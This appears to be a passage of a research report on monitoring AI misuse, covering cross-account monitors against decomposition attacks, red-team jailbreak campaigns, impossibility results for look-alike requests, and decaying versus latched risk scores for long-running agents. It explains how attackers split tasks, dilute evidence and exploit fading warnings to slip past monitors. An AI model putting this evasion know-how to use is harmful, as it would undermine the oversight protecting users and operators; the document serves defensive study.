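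A capability record would fit such contracts better than a store of messages, because it doesn't need the original text. A list of 200 yes-or-no marks takes up 25 bytes, and the provider could delete the session as soon as the model had marked it. However, an investigator could not then check whether a mark was correct, and if experts later added a capability to the list, the model could not look for it in old sessions. The marks would also reveal something about a customer's work, and customers might object to a provider keeping them for years. CX Today advises companies to ask whether a promise of zero retention also covers metadata and safety signals.

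Customers have already resisted having their conversations stored for longer. According to CX Today, the 30-day rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their internal use of Anthropic's models, and some banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them at all. Anthropic has tried to limit the intrusion by blocking all staff from reading the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

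Anthropic released Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its alternative for such customers, as a public beta in late November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Until customers move to the new system, Anthropic is offering some of them zero data retention with the Fable models for internal business applications.

The two companies differ in who receives an alert. Anthropic sends alerts to the customer, whose staff review them. This works well when someone has stolen the customer's credentials or an agent misbehaves on its own, because the customer wants to stop the activity and knows what normal work looks like. It is much less useful if the customer is the attacker. Under Private Safety Processing, the customer gets the full alert, but OpenAI also learns its category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act. OpenAI's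 staff can't read the underlying messages unless the customer shares them, so they may have to decide about a suspicious account without seeing what it did.

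## A monitor that compares activity across accounts

A detector that keeps one record per user, like Magnet, can't combine evidence from several accounts. The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues is designed to do this by comparing requests from all users. An earlier monitor by some of the same researchers analyzed one user at a time.

### The 2025 benchmark

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an attacker gains by splitting a harmful question and how well a monitor can detect the splitting. The test questions had to be ones that safety-trained models refuse and weaker models without safeguards can't answer, because an attacker could get any other question answered without splitting it.

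A language model wrote 4,800 candidate questions. The researchers kept the 4,042 on which several strong models agreed about the answer, and then kept the 1,227 of those that safety-trained models refused. After they removed the questions that weak models could answer, 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions remained. Attackers who put the biology questions directly to GPT-5 got about 1% right, because it refused nearly all of them. Attackers who split the questions got 45% right, although some of those answers were probably correct guesses, since the questions were multiple choice.

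The monitor stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, and a language model read them together to judge the user. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. The stored list helped most when a capable model read it. Compared with judging requests separately, it raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with one of 8 billion. Mixing in many harmless requests still caused far more false positives with every model.

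The test assumed that each attacker kept one stable account. Changing accounts takes money and effort and can itself look suspicious, as Brown and colleagues argued. But the distillation networks that Anthropic found had thousands of accounts, so these drawbacks do not deter every attacker.

### Filing requests by meaning

The 2026 monitor looks for cyber misuse and files requests by what they are about, regardless of who sent them. Javed and Paxson's password detector also ignored the source at first, but it could count failed logins. Here the monitor has to recognize related requests from their meaning, which it does in four steps:

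1. It scores how suspicious the new request looks.
2. An embedding model turns the request into a vector that represents its meaning.
3. The monitor assigns the request to a group of similar requests from all users. Each group keeps its most suspicious examples.
4. If the request or its group has gathered enough suspicion, a language model reads a summary of the group and these examples, then allows or refuses the request.

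In the fourth step, the model gives more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one. This step is slow but runs rarely, so about 99% of traffic had almost no added delay.

According to the model's instructions, the rules used in the test are deliberately strict and can block legitimate defensive security work. Some of the false positives may therefore come from the rules rather than from comparing accounts.

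### Why the groups form on arrival

Sorting requests into groups by similarity is called clustering. A program that reclustered everything after each request would have to compare every item with every other, which for M items means

M(M − 1)/2

comparisons. Online clustering instead assigns each request once, when it arrives. The program stores only the average vector of each group, called its centroid, and compares the new request with the centroids. With 10,000 groups, this takes 10,000 comparisons. Comparing all the centroids with one another would take about 50 million, even without going back to the individual requests.

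Updating a centroid is cheap too. In the simplest method, when a request with vector x becomes the nth member of a group,

new centroid = old centroid + (x − old centroid)/n

The program doesn't need the earlier vectors for this. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's memory use grew in proportion to the number of groups, and its compute use stayed close to the amount expected from one comparison per group.

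The disadvantage is that the program must assign each request to a group before later requests arrive. Two requests may look unrelated until a third connects them, and by then they may be in different groups. Reclustering could correct this, but a simple online method doesn't move requests after assigning them.

### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated data-center traffic in which each attack campaign split one cyber task across several accounts. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught their test attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks by agents.

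The table shows how many campaigns each monitor caught and how often it refused something in a harmless conversation.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The standard monitor's recall may look surprisingly high next to the one-fifth figure because the two measure different things. The one-fifth figure is a ratio between two kinds of attack, while recall counts a campaign as caught if the monitor flags any of its harmful steps. A campaign with several conversations therefore gives the monitor several chances to catch it. If the monitor had a 20% chance of flagging each of five conversations, independently, it would catch the campaign with a probability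 of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A lower alarm threshold would also raise recall, but it would produce more false positives.

The larger test had 27,200 harmless conversations, so a false positive rate of 1.47% means the monitor wrongly refused something in about 400 of them. With 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation, there were about 272 attack conversations. Even if the monitor had flagged all of these, about 60% of the flagged conversations would have been harmless, and that share would be higher if attacks were rarer.

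The advantage over the standard monitor is also based on few attacks. If each campaign used at least two conversations, the 272 conversations came from at most 136 campaigns, and the difference of 10.8 percentage points corresponds to at most 15 campaigns. The result is good evidence that comparing accounts helps in this test, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Why more traffic makes detection harder

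Brown and colleagues report that the monitor keeps its advantage as harmless traffic increases, but that the advantage narrows at very high volumes. The rows for the two traffic levels can't show this trend, because their false positive rates differ.

One likely reason is that harmless requests that look suspicious displace attack steps from the examples the language model reads. Suppose a group contains ten attack steps, one harmless request in 200 looks just as suspicious, and the model reads the 20 most suspicious examples. If the group also contains 1,000 harmless requests, about five of them look suspicious, so the model can read all ten attack steps. With 10,000 harmless requests, about 50 look suspicious, and on average only about three attack steps are among the 20 examples the model reads.

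The monitor could recover some of the missing steps by reading more examples, but this would cost more and add more harmless material. Using more groups would also help if they separated attacks from ordinary work, but narrower groups are more likely to split an attack. A larger customer base therefore makes the monitor's task harder even if the number of attackers stays the same.

### How early the alarm comes

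Brown and colleagues measure time to detection as the number of attacker steps before the monitor flags a harmful one. The time is zero if the monitor refuses the first harmful step, and the campaign's full length if the monitor misses the campaign.

With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the new monitor took 25.4 steps to detect a campaign, about 32% fewer than the standard monitor's 37.2. These figures appear to be 99th percentiles, so both monitors would detect typical campaigns sooner.

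The new monitor also caught more campaigns in this comparison, with a recall of 85.0% compared with 68.3% for the standard monitor. Because a missed campaign counts at full length, catching more campaigns can reduce the time to detection even if the monitor catches none of them sooner. At 85.0% recall, the new monitor had a false positive rate of 4.30%, which would mean flagging about 1,170 harmless conversations in the larger test. The standard monitor had a false positive rate of 9.01% at the same recall, or about 2,450 conversations.

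The measure does not show whether an alarm came too early, a common fault in the single-conversation test by Pramod and colleagues. In that test, monitors that judged the agent's actions gave their first alarm between the agent's first harmful action and the attack's completion in only 33% to 50% of decomposition attacks. When evidence comes from many accounts, an early refusal may also block an unrelated user whose request merely resembles part of an attack.

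### Two months of attacks

Six red-teamers spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor to find its weaknesses. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They tried to solve public hacking exercises that a strong model could solve but the weaker models available to them generally couldn't.

The red-teamers could see the monitor's scores and groups and reset its memory. Real attackers would not normally have this access, so the exercise was demanding. It revealed that ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false positives. It also revealed that the monitor sometimes split one attack among neighboring groups, which delayed the review, so the repaired version considers several related groups for each request.

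The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which red-teamers tried to mislead it. It also caught all 29 sessions that divided a task within one conversation, but with so few cases it could still miss up to about 10% of such attacks.

Brown and colleagues were surprised that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safety training. Someone developing a jailbreak tries many variants, which resemble one another even when they come from different accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then leveled off.

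Comparing activity across accounts should help against attackers who develop their methods on the service they are attacking. The red-teamers averaged more than 86 attempts per user ID, which left plenty of evidence. Someone who arrives with a working jailbreak and uses it once would leave much less.

Brown and colleagues conclude that the monitor does not solve the problem, because a determined attacker can still hide evidence and partly complete a task. Their results support this, since the monitor missed about a third of the campaigns at the 1.47% false positive rate. Even a campaign that the monitor catches may already have completed some harmful steps.

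### A harder test with look-alike requests

The closest thing to a replication is in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), where Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested an adapted version of the monitor alongside other designs. They built 91 synthetic programming tasks that together required 365 pieces of work, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. Each monitor was allowed to refuse at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of ordinary requests.

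Within these limits, the version modeled on Brown and colleagues' monitor refused nothing, so every attack succeeded. This is weak evidence against the original monitor, because the language model that scored the groups had only 2 billion parameters, it received at most 400 characters of each request, and its scores hardly varied. The limits also apply to single requests, while Brown and colleagues count whole conversations, so the false positive rates are not directly comparable.

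The theoretical argument in the same paper is more serious because it applies even to a perfect judge. Suppose a company receives requests for three different pieces of a harmful task, each from a different account. One person may be collecting all three answers, or three strangers may each need one. If the requests and everything the company knows about the accounts are identical in both cases, no monitor can tell the two cases apart.

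The monitor can still stop the task by refusing one necessary piece, but it then has to refuse that piece to everyone. With one look-alike for each of the 365 pieces, the monitor must refuse at least 91 look-alikes (25% of them) to stop all 91 tasks. With the 11,393 collected look-alikes, the minimum is 1,998 (17.5%). These minimums apply even if the monitor perfectly recognizes what each request provides.

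How much this matters in practice depends on how many innocent customers ask for the same pieces. Sun and colleagues deliberately created many of these look-alike requests and do not claim that real traffic has the same proportion. Account information can also change the result. If the look-alikes came from established, recognizable groups and the attack came from new ones, an ideal monitor could stop every task while refusing only about 0.8% of the look-alikes. This holds only for an attacker who makes one fixed attempt. The researchers recommend reliable ways of linking accounts and measures that make new identities hard or expensive to create.

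Results for a related design also failed to carry over. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups requests without any account data. One embedding model learns to place parts of the same harmful goal close together, even when they concern different subjects. A second, unchanged model checks the matches to avoid linking innocent users interested in the same topic. On the developers' own synthetic data, TwinGate had recall above 76% and a false positive rate below 0.2%.

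In the later test, which has the same first author as TwinGate, the system blocked nothing when held to both limits. Settings that met only the limit for look-alikes blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary requests. A false positive rate measured on one set of harmless requests can therefore be badly wrong for another.

### What real traffic might change

Simulated traffic can't show how much a company's own customers resemble one another. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, examined this with real chat logs. The study is about accounts that work together to copy a model's abilities rather than cyber misuse, but in both cases a monitor struggles to distinguish a campaign from customers with common interests.

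Accounts can show similar activity for innocent reasons, such as students having the same homework or employees running the same script. Khilar calls this benign coordination. The study measured it by comparing the strongest pattern shared among accounts with the strongest one in shuffled data. A ratio of 1 would mean no more coordination than chance. The ratio was 1.14 in one period and 2.22 in a later one, so a monitor tested in the first period would have encountered much more benign coordination in the second.

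In the later period, Khilar's detectors caught simple copying campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. But they also flagged harmless work. In an earlier test, a customer evaluating a model from 3 or 10 accounts set off one detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as a copying campaign did. A security team that tests its own systems from several accounts might also set off a monitor for cyber misuse.

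A short calculation shows why such customers limit detection. Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign is active in a share π of weeks. A monitor that detects the campaign with probability d must also flag the harmless group with probability d, which by itself causes false alarms in a share πd of weeks. If the operator accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, then

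πd ≤ α, so d ≤ α/π

If the limit is 1% and a harmless group is active in 10% of weeks, the monitor can detect the campaign in at most 10% of weeks.

If the campaign differs even slightly from ordinary use, the monitor can collect evidence over time. The best sequential test, of the kind that Jung and colleagues used against port scans, needs an average of about

ln(1/α)/D weeks

where D is the average evidence gained per week, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With α at 1%, a campaign that yields 1 unit of evidence a week takes about 5 weeks to detect, and one that yields 0.1 takes about 46. A monitor that deletes its evidence after 30 days could catch the first only if it came in faster than average, and would probably miss the second.

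Real traffic also changes. Khilar set alarm thresholds once, using early weeks of traffic, and aimed for false alarms in 1% of weeks, but false alarms occurred in 12% of later weeks. Basing the thresholds on recent traffic helped, but an attack already present in that traffic could then affect them.

The share of accounts involved in an attack affected detection the most. In the main tests, attackers controlled 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts. When they controlled 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the target. A network of 50 accounts among 100,000 is only 0.05%. The logs came from a consumer chat service and identified users only by internet address, so the exact limit may differ for AI agents.

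Comparing requests worked much better when the company already knew some of the attackers' accounts. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method identified 96% to 100% of the total. That result used thresholds chosen with hindsight and assumed the company knew the campaign's size, so a real investigation would probably find fewer. But a company could find the first accounts through a shared payment card or a report from another company, and the monitor would then only have to find others that behave like them.

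## Risk scores that fade with time

A monitor that has linked all the actions in an attack can still miss it if the earlier warnings have faded before the harmful action. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in agents that receive one goal from a person and then work unattended in repeated cycles. In each cycle, the agent looks for new tasks in places such as an issue tracker or a message feed, carries them out, checks the results, saves notes for later and decides whether to continue.

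The agent's notes last from one cycle to the next, but the usual safeguards start every run with an empty record. An attacker can therefore build on progress from earlier cycles, while the safeguards keep no evidence from them. Some of the agent's actions, such as transferring money or deleting records, are also irreversible.

Small failure rates can add up over many cycles. If a defense failed independently in 5% of cycles, the chance of at least one failure in 14 cycles would be about 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Wu and colleagues warn against relying on this calculation, because a fixed rule blocks the same attack every time.

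### When a monitor of single runs can do no better than chance

Their main theoretical result concerns monitors that judge each cycle separately. Let V₁, …, V_N be everything such a monitor receives in N cycles, including any old notes that the agent recalls. Suppose these views have the same joint distribution in attacks and in matching harmless jobs, which means that every combination of views is equally likely in both. Then

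P(alarm in at least one cycle | attack) = P(alarm in at least one cycle | harmless job)

The monitor computes its alarms from the views, so if the views follow the same distribution for the attacks and the matching harmless jobs, the alarms do too. However capable the monitor was, if it caught 90% of these attacks, it would also flag 90% of the matching harmless jobs.

The paper's abstract applies this to any attack whose evidence is spread over several cycles, but the proof covers fewer cases. An attack can fall outside the proof even if each part looks harmless, because a monitor that sees only the last cycle can still read the earlier parts if the agent recalls them in that cycle. Wu and colleagues therefore do not claim that the condition holds for one of their own test attacks, which assembles its content from parts in different cycles.

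Under this condition, storing the views does not by itself improve a monitor. Memory does help if, for example, a random ten-digit number appears in each of two cycles and the two numbers match only in attacks. Neither number alone indicates an attack, but a monitor that stored the first can compare it with the second. The theorem does not apply to this case because the pair of numbers has a different distribution in attacks.

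When an attack and a harmless job look identical to the monitor, it needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a record of when the operator approved a task. Wu and colleagues show that an outer monitor would make no mistakes if it had a check that was always positive in attacks and never in harmless jobs. This result follows directly from assuming that such a check exists. The check can also prevent harm only if it comes before the irreversible action.

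Monitors of single runs worked fairly well in tests where the evidence appeared within a run. Wu and colleagues used the SafeHarness design as their single-run defense and tested it in 485 attacked jobs at each of three lengths. Attacks succeeded in 2.9% of jobs with five cycles and in 6.2% of jobs with either ten or 20, so the failures did not keep adding up. In jobs with ten cycles, agents without any defense took an average of 3.07 irreversible actions that broke the authorization rules or came with evidence of an attack, compared with 0.08 for agents with SafeHarness.

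### How long a warning stays in force

One way to carry evidence from cycle to cycle is a fading risk score:

new score = max(risk found in this cycle, decay factor × old score)

A gate then blocks certain tasks while the score is at or above a limit. In the paper's test, the decay factor is 0.7 and the limit is 0.5. A warning of 0.8 falls to 0.56 after one cycle and to 0.392 after two, so the gate reopens even though nobody has investigated the warning.

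In general, a warning of size ρ lapses after k cycles without new evidence, where

k = ⌊ln(ρ/θ) / ln(1/γ)⌋ + 1

Here θ is the limit, γ is the decay factor, and the brackets mean rounding down. The paper's settings give ⌊1.32⌋ + 1 = 2 cycles. The formula does not depend on the length of the job, so a warning lasts as long in a job of ten cycles as in one of 10,000. If a cycle takes a minute, the warning lapses after two minutes, probably before anyone has read it.

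A designer can choose slower decay. With a decay factor of 0.9954, a warning of 0.8 stays active for about 100 cycles, but one of 0.55 lasts only about 20, so stronger evidence lasts longer. Similarly, the port scan detector Spice kept unusual packets longer than ordinary ones.

This score takes the larger of two values instead of adding them, so it preserves strong warnings but does not accumulate weak ones. For example, five warnings of 0.2 in a row leave the score at 0.2.

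Wu and colleagues compared three ways of updating the score on the same 200 jobs, keeping everything else the same. Each job contained one warning of 0.8 and later a task that the monitor should have blocked because of that warning. The table shows how often the monitor let that task through.

| Rule for old warnings | One cycle after the warning | Two cycles after | Four cycles after |
|---|---|---|---|
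| Forget at once | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Fade by a factor of 0.7 | 0.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Keep at full strength (latch) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The jump from 0% to 97% comes exactly where the formula predicts. Once the gate opened, the attack succeeded as often as the agent completed the same task in harmless jobs, so nothing else in the system stopped it. Those harmless jobs contained no warnings, so the comparison does not measure the harm a latch does when a warning is mistaken.

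### LoopHarness

The latch in this test is part of LoopHarness, a system that Wu and colleagues built around an existing single-run defense. Its five parts keep their records for the whole job:

- An intake monitor checks each task before the agent starts it. The task must lie within the permitted scope, and it can't claim more trust than the channel it came through can vouch for. If the monitor has rejected a task, the task can return only with an authorization issued after the rejection.
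- The risk score follows the formula above until the system records a violation of one of its rules. From then on, the decay factor is 1.
- A memory guard gives every saved note a tag, computed from the note, the previous tag and a secret key, so that later changes to saved notes are detectable. It can lower a note's level of trust automatically, but raising it requires a signed authorization.
- A stopping arbiter compares the agent's account of each cycle with what its tools actually did. It can also ask a second language model, at most once per cycle.
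- A governor takes away the agent's more powerful tools as the risk score rises, and stops the job when the score or the number of suspicious irreversible actions reaches a limit.

Only violations that a rule can decide, such as tampering with saved notes or resubmitting rejected work, set the latch; a high score alone does not. A language model's strong suspicion still fades at the usual rate, so the latch adds no protection against an attack that raises suspicion without breaking a rule. However, the list of violations also includes confirmed injections and confirmed attacks within a run, which may depend on a model's judgment.

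LoopHarness leaves the severity of an action's consequences and the checking model's uncertainty out of the score. Either can lead to a closer review in the same cycle, but neither affects later cycles. An authorized deletion may have serious consequences without being a sign of attack. If severity carried over, an agent whose job includes many deletions would gradually lose its tools.

### A limit on irreversible actions

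Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of unauthorized irreversible actions in a job is at most

B + m − 1 + m/δ

B is the number of suspicious irreversible actions at which the governor stops the job, and m is the largest number of irreversible actions possible in one cycle. δ is the lowest probability that the arbiter flags a cycle and stops the job when the cycle contains an action that the rules accept but the operator would not have wanted.

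Suppose B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5. For actions that break the rules, the count is at most 2 at the governor's last check before it stops the job, and at most 2 more actions can follow before the next check, which gives B + m − 1 = 4. For actions that the rules accept, the arbiter stops the job after an average of at most 1/0.5 = 2 cycles containing such actions. Each cycle has at most 2 of them, which adds another 4. The total is therefore at most 8 on average, however many cycles the job lasts.

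The first 4 is a firm maximum because it depends only on recorded facts, so it would hold even if the checking model helped the attacker. The second 4 is an average, so a particular job can exceed it. The paper's formula puts the chance of ten or more such actions at 0.5⁴ at most, or about 6%.

This second part also depends heavily on δ, which nobody has measured. If δ were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the limit would rise from 8 to 44. In a test with 18 kinds of adaptive attack, the system countered at least 51% of the attempts of every kind, or at least 39% when the agent's own model did the checking. None of these attacks succeeded in the end. The percentages are not estimates of δ because they are not limited to actions that the rules had accepted.

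An operator can reduce the dependence on δ by writing stricter rules, so that fewer unwanted actions count as permitted. But the formula counts actions regardless of their size, so a single transfer that empties a bank account counts as one action.

The bound does not depend on the latch, so it would also hold with a fading score. The latch only prevents a closed gate from reopening merely because time has passed.

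### Attacks made to fit the rules

In the main test, attacks succeeded in 88.4% to 97.6% of jobs under five simpler setups, including no defense and SafeHarness alone. With LoopHarness, attacks succeeded in 0.1% of jobs, or one in 1,000, and the agent still completed 96.9% of the harmless target tasks.

The researchers designed each of the five kinds of attack to break one rule that a particular part of LoopHarness enforces.

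| Rule that the attack broke | Part responsible | Success without that part | Success with all parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval must be newer than the rejection | Intake monitor | 97.5% | 0.0% |
| Saved policies must not change unnoticed | Memory guard | 96.0% | 0.0% |
| Reported results must match what the tools did | Stopping arbiter | 97.5% | 0.0% |
| A task blocked by a warning must stay blocked | Risk score | 97.0% | 0.0% |
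| A finished task must not run again | Governor | 97.0% | 0.5% |

The simpler arrangements did badly because they had no such rules. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 97.6% of the time, about as often as the agent completed harmless tasks (97.4%), because the forbidden tasks were ordinary ones that the agent could do. The results show that each part enforces its rule, but not how LoopHarness would do against attacks that break none of the rules. Wu and colleagues similarly describe the test as an evaluation of the controller's contracts, not an estimate of how well it generalizes.

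Unexpectedly, in 97% of jobs without the governor, the agent also carried out the tasks that an earlier warning should have blocked. The score was still there, but no part of the system acted on it.

Attacks whose evidence appears inside a run are a somewhat more independent test, because the researchers did not tune the system on those tasks. LoopHarness reduced the success rate of these attacks from 6.2% to zero. All the results come from a single execution with one assignment of models to roles.

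### The price of never forgetting

A latch also gives an attacker a way to stop legitimate work. Wu and colleagues tested attacks whose only aim was to set the latch, and agents using LoopHarness completed none of their workloads. Agents completed all of them with SafeHarness alone or with a fading score added to it. A workload counted as incomplete if even one task was blocked, so the agents using LoopHarness may still have done much of their work.

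The system also recorded no forced stop by the governor or the memory guard in these jobs. Such a stop would have passed the problem to the operator. The score was apparently high enough to block a task but too low to stop the job. This can leave an agent restricted without anyone deciding whether it should be. Wu and colleagues warn that such a system also needs staff to respond when it refers a problem to them.

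False alarms can have the same effect. Suppose a monitor wrongly issues a blocking warning in one cycle out of 1,000. With a permanent latch, about 63% of agents would be blocked after 1,000 cycles and more than 99% after 5,000. If each warning lasted 20 cycles, only about 2% would be blocked at any given time.

If LoopHarness records a violation by mistake, neither that warning nor any later risk fades, so the score can only stay level or rise for the rest of the job.

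Security labels have a similar problem. Information-flow control attaches a label such as "confidential" to data and to everything produced from that data. Labels then spread until they block a lot of harmless work, which security researchers call label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread among groups of agents. The share of actions carried out under a sensitive label fell when agents had more direct connections and when sensitive tools were confined to a few agents. But even an ideal layout could not prevent the loss of harmless work, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to remove labels.

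### Clearing a warning

Wu and colleagues recommend that a warning stay in force until it is explicitly cleared, instead of expiring with time. The clearance should be authenticated, so that neither the agent nor an attacker can forge it, and should cover only a specified part of the agent's work. LoopHarness does not implement this for its risk score, so the paper has no evidence of how well it would work. The intake monitor does something similar for rejected tasks, accepting an authorization only if the operator issued it after the rejection.

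The idea is familiar from information-flow control. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two kinds of controlled exception. Declassification permits the release of specified sensitive information, and endorsement lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed design. The system keeps a label for each agent, recording who may receive its information and how far to trust it. Anything the agent reads either leaves the label unchanged or makes it stricter, so if the label blocks an email, further reading cannot unblock it.

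A person, a fixed rule or another model can then approve that one email. The approval covers only that exact action, including its recipient and content, and stays within limits the operator set in advance. The label stays as strict as before. The agent can also examine untrusted material in a temporary branch, so the material doesn't affect the main agent's label.

In tests, the system scored 64.2% to 91% on measures of useful work, and Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attack in 1,320 protected episodes. The tests used labels on data, so they support this form of clearance in general but do not measure how it would work with a risk score.

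Approving single actions works well when the warning was justified but a particular action is safe. If the approval is a mistake, the damage is limited to that action. But if the warning itself was mistaken, someone would have to approve each blocked action, and people who get many such requests tend to stop reading them carefully. In that case, an investigator should be able to withdraw the warning, leaving a signed record of which warning it was and why it was wrong.

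### When fading makes sense

Clearance takes somebody's time, which is hard to justify when the evidence is weak and often mistaken. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that treats strong and weak evidence differently. The monitor predicts what a proposed action would lead to, then gives one score for immediate danger and another for risk that builds up over many steps. The second score reacts to faint early signs, so the monitor smooths it with a fading average and an average over a recent window, which keep old evidence from dominating.

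A monitor can also keep weak evidence without letting it fade, if it controls the false alarm rate over the whole run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) discusses a method that, like the port scan test, keeps a likelihood ratio. This ratio compares how likely the evidence so far is in unsuccessful runs with how likely it is in successful ones. In successful runs, its expected value is 1 at every step. Ville's inequality then guarantees that at most a share α of successful runs ever reach a ratio of 1/α, however long they last. With an alarm threshold of 100, at most 1% of successful runs would cause a false alarm.

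Repeated checks without this kind of control can raise many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested methods for detecting changes in the quality of language model systems. On streams where nothing had changed, a common rolling test raised false alarms 67% of the time in one dataset and 75% in another, while a sequential method did so 3% of the time. These were not security tests, but monitors of AI agents also make repeated checks.

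The guarantee holds only if the designer knows how scores behave in ordinary runs. Like the port scan test, the method is also vulnerable to dilution. Unlike a provenance graph, it does not show whether an old warning is related to the current action.

LoopHarness's division between rule violations and other evidence is therefore sensible, provided that someone can clear the violations. When other evidence raises strong suspicion, a provider could keep the gate closed until someone reviews the warning, and let only weaker suspicions fade without review. With one mistaken warning per 1,000 cycles, an agent that completes 1,000 cycles a day would need about one review a day. People could handle that for ten agents, but for 10,000, another model would have to do most of the reviews.
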